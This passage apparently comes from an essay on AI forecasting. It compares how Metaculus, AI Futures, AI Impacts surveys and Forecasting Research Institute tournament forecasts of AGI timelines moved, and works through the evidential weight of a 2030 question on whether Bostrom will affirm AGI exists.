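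The Metaculus date could have moved later without forecasters becoming more doubtful about AI. Someone who gives an event a steady 20% chance of happening each year will always have a median about three years away, so their date moves a year later for every year it doesn't happen. The date can also slip if current systems could pass all the tests but nobody has run them all on a single system. The AI Futures milestones depend much more directly on how well AI writes software, so the two forecasts could diverge even if both groups of forecasters had drawn the same lessons from the year's events.

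None of these comparisons shows that shared evidence has narrowed the spread of opinion. The tournament results suggest that both groups had reason to expect faster progress. Researchers' forecast dates moved earlier across the AI Impacts surveys, but each survey used a new sample. The institute's monthly panel could provide better evidence because it surveys the same people repeatedly, but the institute would need to publish how individuals' dates changed, not just the group medians.

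The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected a no.
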